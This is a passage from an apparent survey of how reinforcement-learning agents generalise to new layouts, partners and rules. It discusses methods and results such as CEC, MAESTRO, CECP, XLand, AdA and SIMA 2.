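In the fixed Dual Destination game, "go up" and "go down" are equally good rules for a player whose partner does the opposite, and self-play settles on one by chance. When the goals move in every episode, "go up" usually doesn't reach a goal. A rule that works in every layout has to refer to the goals and the other player, such as "take the goal my partner is not heading for". That rule also works with a partner that has learned to go up.

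With $10^{17}$ possible kitchens, an agent almost never sees the same layout twice, so memorising a separate arbitrary choice for each one is useless and a general rule is easier to learn. Varied layouts also put the agent in many more states, which by itself improved cross-play in the state augmentation experiments. The CEC results do not separate these two explanations.

The agents' movements in Counter Circuit are consistent with both. Of two agents trained only in that kitchen, one always circled clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and they struggled to work together. A CEC agent used both pots and both onion piles, and could work with either agent.

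But varied layouts discourage only conventions tied to particular places. In the passage game, "step to your own left" works in a passage of any length or direction, so agents trained separately on a million different passages could still settle on different sides. "Circle clockwise" also works when a kitchen is rotated, because rotation turns "left" on the map into "up" but doesn't change which way is clockwise.

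Zhang and colleagues found this kind of split among agents trained on varied layouts. Some agents preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise when holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring. In a foraging game where two players had to meet at one of two goals, agents trained this way also coped with new goal positions but scored lower with new partners.

A harder version of Dual Destination suggests the same limit. Jha and colleagues added a second pair of goals in another colour, and the players could succeed by occupying either pair. CEC still beat the other methods, but its score with new partners fell from 0.931 to 0.404 in the fixed layout and from 0.966 to 0.446 in new ones. The extra goals may have made the game harder to learn in general, but they also meant the players had to agree on a colour, which moving the goals around does not settle.

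## Training on varied environments and varied co-players together

Agents that practise with many partners in one kitchen fail when the kitchen changes. Training by self-play in many kitchens can still leave agents with incompatible conventions. An obvious remedy is to vary both the environment and the co-players during training, but it is hard to decide which to combine, because an opponent who is easy to beat in one level may be very hard to beat in another.

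### Choosing a level and an opponent as a pair

Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, extend unsupervised environment design to competitive games between two players. They point out that a level with no walls may be hardest against an opponent who attacks head-on, while a level full of winding corridors may be hardest against a defensive one. To show why this matters, they give invented values for a student's regret against three opponents in four levels:

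| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| **Opponent B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| **Opponent C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chooses the level and the opponent separately can only compare the average regret for each level and for each opponent. It picks level 3 and opponent C, a pair for which the student's regret is 0.4. The highest regret in the table is 0.6, for opponent A in level 1. The teacher misses this pair because the student copes well with A in levels 2 and 4, and with B and C in level 1, which lowers the averages for both A and level 1.

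The same thing happened with a trained agent. Samvelyan and colleagues estimated the agent's regret against each of its training opponents in 16 random levels. Pairing the opponent and the level that each had the highest average regret did not produce the highest regret.

### How MAESTRO works

MAESTRO builds on Prioritized Level Replay, which stores levels with high estimated regret and returns to them. Instead of one buffer of levels, it keeps a separate buffer for each opponent. The opponents are frozen copies of the student from earlier in training. Training repeats these steps:

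1. Choose an opponent, strongly favouring the one whose buffer contains the level with the highest regret.
2. With probability one half, replay a level from that opponent's buffer. Otherwise, generate a new random level.
3. Let the student play the opponent there. Update the student's network only if the level came from the buffer.
4. Estimate the student's regret for this pair, and store the level in the opponent's buffer if it ranks among the 1,000 highest.
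5. After many episodes, add a frozen copy of the student to the opponents, with an empty buffer.

If $\mathfrak{B}$ is the set of opponents and $\Lambda(\pi_o)$ is the buffer of opponent $\pi_o$, the favoured opponent is

$$\arg\max_{\pi_o \in \mathfrak{B}}\ \max_{\theta \in \Lambda(\pi_o)} \widehat{\text{Regret}}(\theta, \pi_o).$$

In the table, the opponents' highest regrets are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, so this rule favours A, although C has the highest average. Every other opponent is chosen with probability $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of opponents. With ten opponents and the value $\lambda = 0.1$ used in the experiments, the favoured opponent plays 91% of the time and the others 1% each.

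Frozen opponents keep the stored scores meaningful. In ordinary self-play the opponent changes with every update, so a stored score soon refers to an opponent that no longer exists. The student also changes, but MAESTRO recalculates a level's score each time the student replays it. Keeping old opponents also helps prevent the cycles that self-play can get stuck in.

### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

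Samvelyan and colleagues prove that, in zero-sum games, if training reaches an equilibrium, the student's policy is part of a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each player does as well as possible given the information it has. The opponent in this equilibrium has information identifying the exact level, while the student has only its normal observations. The levels come from a distribution that maximises the student's regret.

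The result is stronger if both players can see everything. Knowing the level then gives the opponent no advantage, because the student can see it too. The student can also adjust its play to each level, so its policy must be part of a Nash equilibrium in every level that the teacher uses.

However, the guarantee has the same limits as the one for single-agent level design, and Samvelyan and colleagues leave open when training will reach an equilibrium. The stronger result does not apply to either game in their experiments, because the players in both have a limited view. One, a racing game, is also not strictly zero-sum, since a car earns some points for reaching a section of track second.

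### Tests on unfamiliar levels and tracks

In LaserTag, two agents move around a grid and try to hit each other with a beam. Each sees only the 5-by-5 area in front of it. After a hit, the shooter gains 1 point, the other agent loses 1 point and the episode ends. The training generator varied the grid from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 and filled up to half of it with walls. The tests used 13 levels designed by people.

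In MultiCarRacing, two cars drive around a track divided into $n$ sections. The first car to reach a section earns $1000/n$ points and the second earns $500/n$. The cars can push and block each other, and each agent sees an image of the area around its own car. Samvelyan and colleagues trained the agents on random curves and tested them on 21 Formula 1 tracks.

They compared MAESTRO with six combinations of existing methods. Each paired either random levels or Prioritized Level Replay with one of three ways to choose opponents: self-play, fictitious self-play, or a version of fictitious self-play that favours opponents the student often loses to. Agents trained by different methods then played each other in the test levels, so both levels and opponents were new. MAESTRO had the highest average return in both games. In the races, it beat every other method and spent less time off the track.

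It also beat specialists in four LaserTag levels and on three racing tracks. Each specialist had trained only on the level or track used in the test, for the same number of updates, and had met less variety in play. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that a varied curriculum helps agents explore and stops them from overfitting to one opponent. Specialists trained for longer or against more varied opponents might do better.

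MAESTRO learned faster and was more robust when it chose opponents by regret than when it chose them at random or by how often they won.

Early in training, the levels that MAESTRO selected for LaserTag became larger and had more walls. Once stronger opponents had joined the population, large mazes produced less regret, and MAESTRO switched to small, crowded grids where the players met sooner. A curriculum over levels alone also added walls but did not shrink the grids as much.

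Unlike the adversary trained to beat KataGo, none of the test opponents had trained specifically to beat MAESTRO, so the tournament measures its performance against a range of capable opponents, not how easily it can be exploited. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) also describes MADRID, a method for finding a trained agent's weaknesses. In simulated football, MADRID groups situations by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in. It repeatedly alters the starting positions and keeps those in which a trained agent has the highest regret compared with a reference policy. This produces a map of situations the agent handles badly, including some that involve the offside rule.

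In MAESTRO's formal definition, the parameters $\theta$ can change the layout, the observations or the dynamics, and the game can be cooperative, competitive or mixed. But the experiments vary levels and opponents in competitive games, while the rules of movement and the way each agent observes the game stay the same. They are therefore evidence only about state shift combined with co-player shift.

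### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

Cooperative versions of this test have been harder. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) train agents on generated kitchens and test them with unfamiliar partners in the five original *Overcooked* kitchens, most of which Carroll and colleagues had designed to make coordination difficult. The generator places up to 15 walls and one or two of each kind of object, including pots, onion piles and serving areas. A mistake with any of these can make a kitchen useless, so designing a good kitchen is harder than designing a maze.

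They compared four ways to choose the training kitchens: random generation, Prioritized Level Replay, ACCEL (which makes small edits to stored levels) and a version of PAIRED, whose teacher learns to build levels. The agents trained for about 400 million steps. The table shows each agent's average reward when it played with a copy of itself, for the network design that worked best overall. The second test used 32 simple kitchens, many of them rotated, mirrored or narrower versions of the same layout.

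| Training kitchens | Five original kitchens | 32 simple kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |

A soup is worth 20 points, so even PAIRED delivered less than one soup per game on average in the original kitchens. An agent trained directly in those five kitchens scored 216.8, so the network could learn them. PAIRED did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between objects. Its score also varied widely between kitchens that required the same strategy but differed in orientation or size.

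Ruhdorfer and colleagues then tested the PAIRED agents with two populations of 24 partners, trained by Fictitious Co-Play and Maximum Entropy Population-based Training. The PAIRED agents were more useful than a cook who stood still, but often only slightly more useful than one who acted at random. In the more complex kitchens, they also did poorly with PAIRED agents from other training runs.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of unfamiliar partners, because agents that can hardly make soup with their own copies in a new kitchen have few coordination skills for a new partner to disrupt. In some of the simpler kitchens, the agents scored higher with partners from other runs than with copies of themselves.

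### The dispute over impossible kitchens

Jha and colleagues object that the challenge lets the generator produce unsolvable kitchens. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that about a quarter of the random kitchens were unsolvable, and that many others required long and inefficient sequences of actions. Like earlier researchers, they had relied on the training method to avoid bad levels, but none of the methods did so reliably, even late in training.

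The unsolvable kitchens wasted training time, but they are unlikely to explain the whole failure. With a quarter of its steps wasted, an agent trained on random kitchens would still have had about 300 million steps in solvable ones.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), the method of Jha and colleagues, requires some knowledge of the test, because its generator takes its walls from the five test kitchens. In what they call a preliminary analysis, they retrained CEC agents and tested them in the 32 simple kitchens, where the agents averaged only 0.46. This suggests that CEC's success depends on kitchens that resemble its training set.

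CEC scored about 131 in the original kitchens with partners from other training runs, ten times as much as PAIRED scored with copies of itself. This difference has at least three possible causes. CEC trained only in solvable kitchens, its training walls matched the test walls, and it trained for 3 billion steps instead of 400 million. Neither study separates these causes.

### Should the curriculum use regret or return?

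Ruhdorfer and colleagues left MAESTRO out of their comparison because they considered its method of choosing opponents hard to adapt to cooperation. You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, adapt it by replacing regret with return. Their method keeps MAESTRO's frozen partners and separate buffers, but each buffer stores the kitchens with the lowest returns. The favoured partner is

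$$\arg\min_{\pi_p \in \mathfrak{B}}\ \min_{\theta \in \Lambda(\pi_p)} \text{Return}(\theta, \pi_p).$$

The reasoning is that a low return shows where the agent and its partner are failing to work together. The weakness of this rule is that a low return can also mean that little reward is available. These invented numbers show the difference:

| Kitchen | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
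|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long corridors | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Open | 200 | 120 | 80 |

A curriculum that favours low returns selects the impossible kitchen first and then the one with long corridors, where the agent already does as well as anyone could, whereas a curriculum based on true regret selects the open kitchen. You et al. avoid impossible kitchens by checking that a cook can reach every object in each of their 6,000 training kitchens. They acknowledge that low returns can also lead the curriculum to pairs of kitchen and co-player that are too difficult for the agent to learn from.

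Despite this weakness, return worked better than regret in their experiments. They tested agents paired with a model of human behaviour in five unfamiliar kitchens. In all five, their method scored higher than MAESTRO, Prioritized Level Replay and training on random kitchens. Prioritized Level Replay also improved when they changed its score from regret to return.

Regret is well defined for a cooperative game, as the shortfall from the best return an agent could get with a given partner in a given kitchen. You et al. conclude that regret is unsuitable for cooperation because it does not measure how well the players coordinate, but this conclusion is too broad. Their experiments used an estimate of regret based on errors in the agent's value predictions, which may have worked badly. PAIRED also relies on a form of regret, and it did best in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge.

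Another possible explanation is that regret is measured in absolute points. An agent that earns 270 of a possible 300 points in an easy kitchen has a regret of 30, while one that earns 20 of a possible 40 in a hard kitchen has a regret of only 20. This would fit the finding that MAESTRO's buffers increasingly filled with easy kitchens during training, while the buffers of the return-based method filled with very hard ones.

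In a study with 20 people, the return-based method scored higher than the other three methods in four of the five kitchens but had no advantage in the hardest. Participants also tended to prefer it and to rate it as more collaborative, except in that kitchen. The other three were all methods for choosing levels, so the study does not show how the return-based method compares with Fictitious Co-Play or CEC.

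The partners were also not very diverse because they were all earlier versions of the same agent, which may differ in skill but share many of its conventions. You and colleagues recognise this limit and plan to look for ways to diversify the partners.

### Partners that can work in any kitchen

Training several partners separately makes them more varied, but a partner trained in only one kitchen is useless in the others. Ruhdorfer and colleagues considered such population methods infeasible for large sets of kitchens, because each kitchen would need its own trained population.

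In an earlier attempt to combine both kinds of variety, Jha and colleagues trained CEC agents with the E3T method, which needs no population, using partners that acted at random half the time. These agents scored 28 in the original kitchens, against 131 for ordinary CEC. In 100 new generated kitchens they averaged 58, more than CEC agents fine-tuned for a single kitchen (42). After the same number of steps, their training reward was about half that of ordinary CEC. Jha and colleagues think the noisy partners made learning harder and that this combination needs larger networks and longer training.

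Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP), a two-stage method from Zhang and colleagues, solves the population problem by training each partner in many kitchens, so that a single population works for every kitchen.

Stage 1 trains the partners, which are ordinary CEC agents with different random seeds. The training population contains six of them, each saved at early, middle and late points in training, as in Fictitious Co-Play. Two more are held out for testing.

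**Stage 2: train the main agent.** The partners are now frozen. In each episode the main agent meets a random partner $\pi_p$ in a random kitchen $m$, and it maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m,\ \pi_p}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \pi_p; m)\right].$$

Unlike MAESTRO, CECP does not look for difficult pairs. It draws kitchens and partners independently and relies on the agent meeting enough combinations.

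### Predicting the next state

So much variety makes it hard for the agent to learn what matters. Zhang and colleagues therefore give it an additional task. A recurrent network summarises the episode so far, $\tau_{0:t}$, as a list of numbers $z_t$. The policy chooses its action from $z_t$, and a second network uses $z_t$ and that action $a_t$ to predict the next state. Training reduces the prediction loss

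$$L_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

and maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda L_{\text{pred}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of prediction.

Suppose the partner is standing at a pot, holding an onion. The number of onions in the pot will rise by one if the partner adds the onion and stay the same if it walks away. The agent knows its own action but not its partner's, so it can predict the next state well only if it anticipates what the partner will do. The loss for that step is 0.22 if the network gives a probability of 0.8 to the state that follows, and 2.30 if it gives that state a probability of 0.1.

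This task is similar to the one DALI uses to infer gravity, but here the main unknown is the partner's behaviour. It also needs no labels for the partner's style or skill.

### The foraging test

Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP in a small foraging game. Two agents share a grid with two goals and earn reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers kept some goal positions and partners out of training, then tested every combination of familiar and new goal positions with familiar and new partners.

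All the methods did well with familiar goals and a familiar partner. Agents trained by ordinary self-play or Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. CEC agents coped with new goal positions, but their scores fell with new partners. With both changes at once, only CECP did well, and CEC scored about half as much.

Separately trained CEC agents adopt different conventions even when they train on varied layouts. These differences cause failures when the agents play together, but they help in CECP's second stage, where the main agent has to work with partners that follow different conventions.

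### Original and generated kitchens

In *Overcooked*, Zhang and colleagues compared CECP with CEC and five methods that train in a single kitchen. They trained the single-kitchen methods separately in each of the five original kitchens, but trained CEC and CECP in generated kitchens that excluded those five. CECP still had the highest average score in the original kitchens, both with partners trained by the same method from other seeds and with models trained to imitate people.

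In 100 newly generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and CECP again scored higher than CEC. These kitchens came from the same generator as CECP's training kitchens, so the test does not address Ruhdorfer and colleagues' objection to CEC.

CECP also needs more training than CEC. Each agent trains for about 3 billion steps, so CECP's six partners and main agent together take about 21 billion, seven times as many as one CEC agent. The comparison does not show how much CEC would improve with the additional steps or a larger network.

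CECP's partners had the advantage of being competent in many kitchens, but the improvement does not seem to come from unusual diversity among them. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners' action probabilities differed in the same states. The difference averaged 0.30 for CECP, 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for CoMeDi, a method designed to produce diverse conventions.

### The study with 73 people

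Each of 73 people recruited online played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They played one 200-step game with each of six types of agent, in random order. CECP earned significantly higher returns than the other five: CEC, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population-based Training, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Participants also rated CECP as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less often.

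The person was a new partner for every agent, but the kitchen was new only to CEC and CECP. The other four agents had trained in it, so CECP beat them despite having to adapt to a new kitchen as well. The study is stronger evidence of generalisation to new people than to new environments, because it used only two kitchens, both built from walls that the generator uses.

The study did not include E3T, which scored higher than CEC when Jha and colleagues tested both with people in the same two kitchens. It also left out the fine-tuned version of CEC. CECP's lead over CEC therefore does not show that CECP is the best choice when a designer knows the kitchen in advance.

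### What the ablation and the agent's memory show

When Zhang and colleagues removed the next-state prediction task, CECP's scores with partners from other seeds clearly fell, so its performance did not come only from the variety of partners and kitchens. The ablation does not show how much CEC would gain from the same prediction task, so it cannot tell us how much of CECP's advantage over CEC comes from the partners and how much from the prediction.

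The agent predicted the movements of both artificial partners and people more accurately than chance. It predicted people's movements better in games with higher scores, perhaps because skilled players are easier to predict.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from $z_t$ whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. It was more accurate than chance, and its accuracy rose during the episode. The same test on CEC's memory showed no such rise. When they applied the classifier to games with people, the people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average, although the relationship was weak.

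The agent also acted differently with partners of different skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot contained two onions and the nearer pot on the right contained one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the nearer pot, which would then need one more from the partner. With a less-trained partner, it tended to walk to the upper pot and add the third onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

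Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully understand how prediction helps. The agent's memory reflects a partner's general level of skill more clearly than the partner's particular intentions, and it mixes information about the partner with information about the kitchen. The researchers expect performance to depend on how varied the training partners and kitchens are. They have not tested CECP in newer versions of *Overcooked* where each cook sees only part of the kitchen.

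### Fixed rules of movement

The kitchens in the CECP experiments are defined to share the same states, actions, transition function, rewards and episode length, and to differ only in their initial-state distribution. The way the agent observes the kitchen is also fixed. Zhang and colleagues describe the partners as having learned under "varied dynamics", but in the terms used here these are varied layouts.

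Next-state prediction might extend to a kitchen with a slippery floor, because the next state would then depend on friction as well as on the partner. However, it would be harder to tell which of them caused a given outcome. If the agent tries to move and stays where it is, it may have slipped, or its partner may have stepped into the same tile. An agent that confuses the two could wait for a partner who is not in the way, or push against one who is. The experiments do not include slippery floors.

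## Agents trained across very large collections of tasks

Most methods described so far prepare an agent for one or two kinds of change. A more ambitious proposal is to train a single agent on so many different tasks that it learns to handle change in general, which would make separate methods unnecessary. DeepMind ran the first large test of this idea in 2021 with an environment called XLand.

### XLand: generated worlds, goals and co-players

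Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe XLand as a 3D space in which a program generates every task. A task $x$ consists of a world $w$, a goal $g_i$ for each of the $n$ players, and a policy for every player except the agent:

$$x = \big(w,\ (g_1, \dots, g_n),\ (\pi_2, \dots, \pi_n)\big).$$

The world is the starting state. It sets the floor plan, which can have several levels joined by ramps, and the positions of the players and movable objects. It also gives each player a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three.

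A goal combines simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent". An episode lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns 1 point for each step on which its goal is met. It sees the world from its own viewpoint and is told its own goal, but not its reward or the other players' goals. It therefore has to judge from what it sees whether it has met its goal.

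In XLand, worlds of nine by nine tiles alone allow more than $10^{16}$ floor plans, and the goals allow more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. But players move the same way in every task, gadgets always work the same way, and objects have similar physical properties. The tasks therefore vary in their states, co-players and goals, while the dynamics stay fixed and the appearance changes little apart from the lighting.

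### How XLand selects training tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. Before training on a proposed task, the system runs ten episodes with the current agent and ten with a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if it passes three tests:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
2. The agent reliably beats the random player, so the task is not hopeless.
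3. The random player scores low, so the reward does not come by chance.

For example, the thresholds might require the agent to beat the random player by more than 2 points in all ten episodes without ever scoring above 450.

The right thresholds change as the agent improves, so Stooke and colleagues trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, they replaced the worse agent with a copy of the better one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

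DeepMind repeated the whole process for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for meeting their goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. According to *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds across 200 billion steps.

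### Percentile scores

Nobody knows the best possible return in each XLand game, so Stooke and colleagues put the scores on one scale by comparing the agent with a set $\Pi$ of trained agents. For each goal, they calculated

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \frac{\min_{\text{co-players}} \mathbb{E}_w[\mathcal{R}(\pi)]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\ \min_{\text{co-players}} \mathbb{E}_w[\mathcal{R}(\pi')]},$$

where the minimum selects the co-players that are worst for the agent, and both the minimum and the maximum may use mixtures of policies. They then sorted the scores from lowest to highest and recorded every percentile up to the 50th. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more.

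Suppose agent A scores 0.6 in every game, while agent B scores 1 in 60% of games and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.6. A is better at the 10th percentile and B at the 50th, so neither counts as better overall. A third agent that scores 1 in 45% of games and 0 in the rest counts as worse than A, because all its successes lie above the median. The measure favours broad competence over excellence in a minority of games.

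### What the XLand agent could and could not do

The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven co-players. One co-player stood still, one acted at random, and the others had trained on simpler versions of XLand. Training excluded the test worlds and games.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the tests, and the rest were impossible even for people. A single rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count, so the percentile scores are more informative. The agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because they are relative to other trained agents rather than perfect play.

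Selecting tasks was essential to this result, because a huge variety of tasks was not enough by itself. In an experiment based on the third generation, removing task selection lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. New agents that started with neither task selection nor the exploration reward failed to learn any meaningful policy.

Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900. In one task, it had to reach an object on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind acknowledges that such behaviour often looks accidental, but it occurred consistently.

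Two of the failures are especially relevant to generalisation. In one, the target was on the far side of a chasm, and the agent fell in and stayed there. No training world had contained a place it could not get out of. As in the example of the corridor with a pit, the agent can't learn from a mistake if it has no chance to try again afterwards.

In the other, the agent had to bring another player onto a particular floor. That player's policy was to follow the agent, so walking to the floor would have worked. Although the agent had trained with many co-players, it never experimented with this one's behaviour and so never discovered that it would follow.

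The agent's successes and failures described so far were zero-shot. Training it for 100 million more steps, or about 30 minutes, on each of a selection of the hand-made tasks raised its average reward from 39% to 77% of the maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same time reached 9%. The fine-tuned agent also learned to lead the other player to the target floor in an easier version of that task.

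### AdA: new rules and repeated trials

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with *production rules*, which change objects when a condition is met. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might appear. Depending on the task, the agent may see all, part or none of a rule.

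Production rules create a dynamics shift, because carrying the same sphere to the same cube can have different results in different tasks. The physics of movement, including friction and gravity, stays as it was in XLand.

The agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task. Each attempt, called a *trial*, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent's memory does not. Training episodes had one to six trials. Reinforcement learning trained the network to make good use of this memory, and the weights stayed fixed during testing. This is called *meta-learning* because training teaches the agent how to learn as well as particular behaviour.

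AdA works on the same principle as RL², which did poorly in Packer and colleagues' 2018 tests, but its memory is a Transformer that can use information from many earlier steps. An ordinary recurrent network did not adapt in the same tasks. AdA also selects its training tasks, and the best selection method was a version of Prioritized Level Replay that uses regret from the last trial.

The test is zero-shot only when the agent gets one trial, because with more trials it also retains what it learned across resets. On 1,000 held-out tasks from the training distribution, AdA's score on its last trial improved with more trials in over 80% of cases. In one hand-made task where combining the wrong objects led to a dead end, AdA tried out combinations and sometimes got stuck when given one or two trials. With eight trials, it did nearly as well on the last one as a version fine-tuned on the test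 tasks.

Bauer and colleagues also gave 30 hand-made tasks to people. The median scores of AdA and the human players improved at similar rates over successive trials. The players reported lag, so their absolute scores may be too low. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

### What scale added to AdA

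Larger models and longer memories improved AdA's results, especially when it had more trials. Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also improved results, and larger models benefited more.

The benefit of scale depended on the training method. When trained from scratch, the largest model, with 265 million Transformer parameters, did much worse than a model with 23 million. It overtook the smaller model only when it spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating a small, trained teacher.

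The results with co-players are more limited. Bauer and colleagues trained a separate version of AdA on both single-player and cooperative tasks. It practised with earlier copies of itself, which the curriculum selected together with the tasks, as in MAESTRO. Pairs of copies learned to divide the work during the test, and they improved over successive trials on almost 90% of the held-out tasks.

AdA's only test partners were a copy of itself and a player that acted at random. The copy shares AdA's conventions and the random player has none, so these tests don't show how AdA would work with an unfamiliar, competent partner that has different conventions.

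### More tasks or more kinds of environment

The difference between XLand and AdA matters for the current argument about scale. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things: collecting more recorded behaviour on the same tasks, adding goals or starting conditions under the same rules, and adding environments with new rules. They consider the third necessary for agents to cope with unfamiliar rules.

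Under this scheme, a new XLand world is only another task, because it changes the starting state. AdA's production rules create new environments, and new controls or a new way of observing the world can too.

New program code does not guarantee a new environment, however. Zhang, Kong and colleagues measure the difference between environments $E$ and $E'$ by what the agent could detect in $H$ steps:

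$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi}\ D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\ P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big).$$

Here $z$ is the record of the agent's observations, actions and feedback, $D$ is a distance between probability distributions, and the supremum is over policies, so the difference is measured under the policy that best reveals it. In the corridor example, reversed controls, a mirrored camera and a driver who inverts commands are at distance zero from one another, so a generator that produced all three would add nothing to the agent's experience beyond what one of them provides.

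Zhang, Kong and colleagues argue for their proposed way of training agents but do not test it experimentally. The proposal is meant for language agents, whose performance they say often collapses when the rules of a familiar environment change.

### A language agent that writes down the rules

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, trained a small language model to discover the rules of three grid games. The agent knew which actions were available but received no rules, and it earned reward only for winning. It repeated this cycle:

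1. Before each move, predict in words what each action would do, and choose the most promising.
2. At regular intervals, compare the written rules with a recent game and revise them.
3. Summarise what worked and what failed in a strategy guide for later games.
4. Use wins and losses to train the model by reinforcement learning.

The rule-writing agent reached a success rate of 97% in *Frozen Lake*, a navigation game, and 84% in *Sokoban*, where the player pushes boxes to target squares. In *Minesweeper* it reached 54%, compared with 26% for an untrained baseline that received the correct rules. An agent without the rule-writing step made little progress in *Minesweeper*, so writing down the rules helped.

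The agent trained and played in the same three games, so these results do not show that it could work out a new game more quickly. The agent also probably began with some knowledge of the rules, contrary to what Wang, Wu and Xu assume, because all three games are well known and a language model has very likely read about them.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a robot model

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared training methods more clearly in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*. They trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, to pick up an object and put it in a container with a simulated robot arm. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner. The other began with 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO. Training for both used 16 objects, 16 table designs and varied positions.

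The table averages their success rates over each group of tests. The last two columns show how much of its original success each version kept.

| Change | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Kept by imitation | Kept by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 94% | | |
| Tables, textures and image noise | 64% | 77% | 82% | 82% |
| Objects, containers and wording | 54% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
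| Positions, starting pose and an object moved mid-task | 40% | 78% | 51% | 83% |

In every visual test by Liu and colleagues, the version trained by reinforcement learning succeeded more often than the one trained by imitation. They conclude that the two methods match on visual changes, but this is true only of the proportional drop in success rate.

Its biggest advantage was in the last group, which mainly tests state shift. During training it had moved through a wider area and learned to recover from failed grasps. The planner's demonstrations contained no failed grasps, so the imitating version had never seen how to recover from one. Explore-Go and state augmentation also help by widening coverage. Demonstrations that included mistakes and corrections might have narrowed the difference.

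The experiment covered one type of task, with no changes to the physics and no other agents. The advantage may also depend on the training setup, since RIPT-VLA showed no such gain from reinforcement learning in LIBERO-Plus. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the gains Liu and colleagues found require training that uses far more resources.

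### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) applied Gemini, the company's pretrained general-purpose model, to whole video games. The resulting agent receives written instructions, sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of human players and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check.

SIMA 2 was trained on seven commercial games and three research environments. When it started from unfamiliar saved positions in these games, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and almost as often as experienced human players. It was weaker at resource gathering and combat.

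The SIMA Team also kept entire games out of training, including *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, and *Minecraft*, where they tested the agent on 50 tasks with 15 starting configurations each. A new game changes the layouts, graphics, menus and rules at once, which is a much wider change than any single-factor benchmark tests. The SIMA Team reports that the agent can complete non-trivial tasks in such games.

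It is harder to say how new these games were to the agent. *Minecraft* was absent from its gameplay training, but Gemini had a great deal of prior knowledge of it. The SIMA Team uses *Minecraft* partly to test how far the agent can rely on that knowledge. They chose *ASKA* because it was released only in June 2024, so less had been written about it, but it requires many of the same skills as the training games, including gathering, crafting and building.

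Specialised training can also damage a pretrained model's existing abilities. The SIMA Team found it crucial to mix Gemini's original training data with the gameplay recordings to preserve the agent's dialogue, vision and reasoning. They report that the final agent kept the original model's core reasoning abilities.

SIMA 2 can also improve by practising in a new game, with Gemini proposing tasks and scoring the attempts. This reduces the need for human data, but the improvement is not evidence of zero-shot generalisation because it comes from further training in the test environment.

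### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar rules

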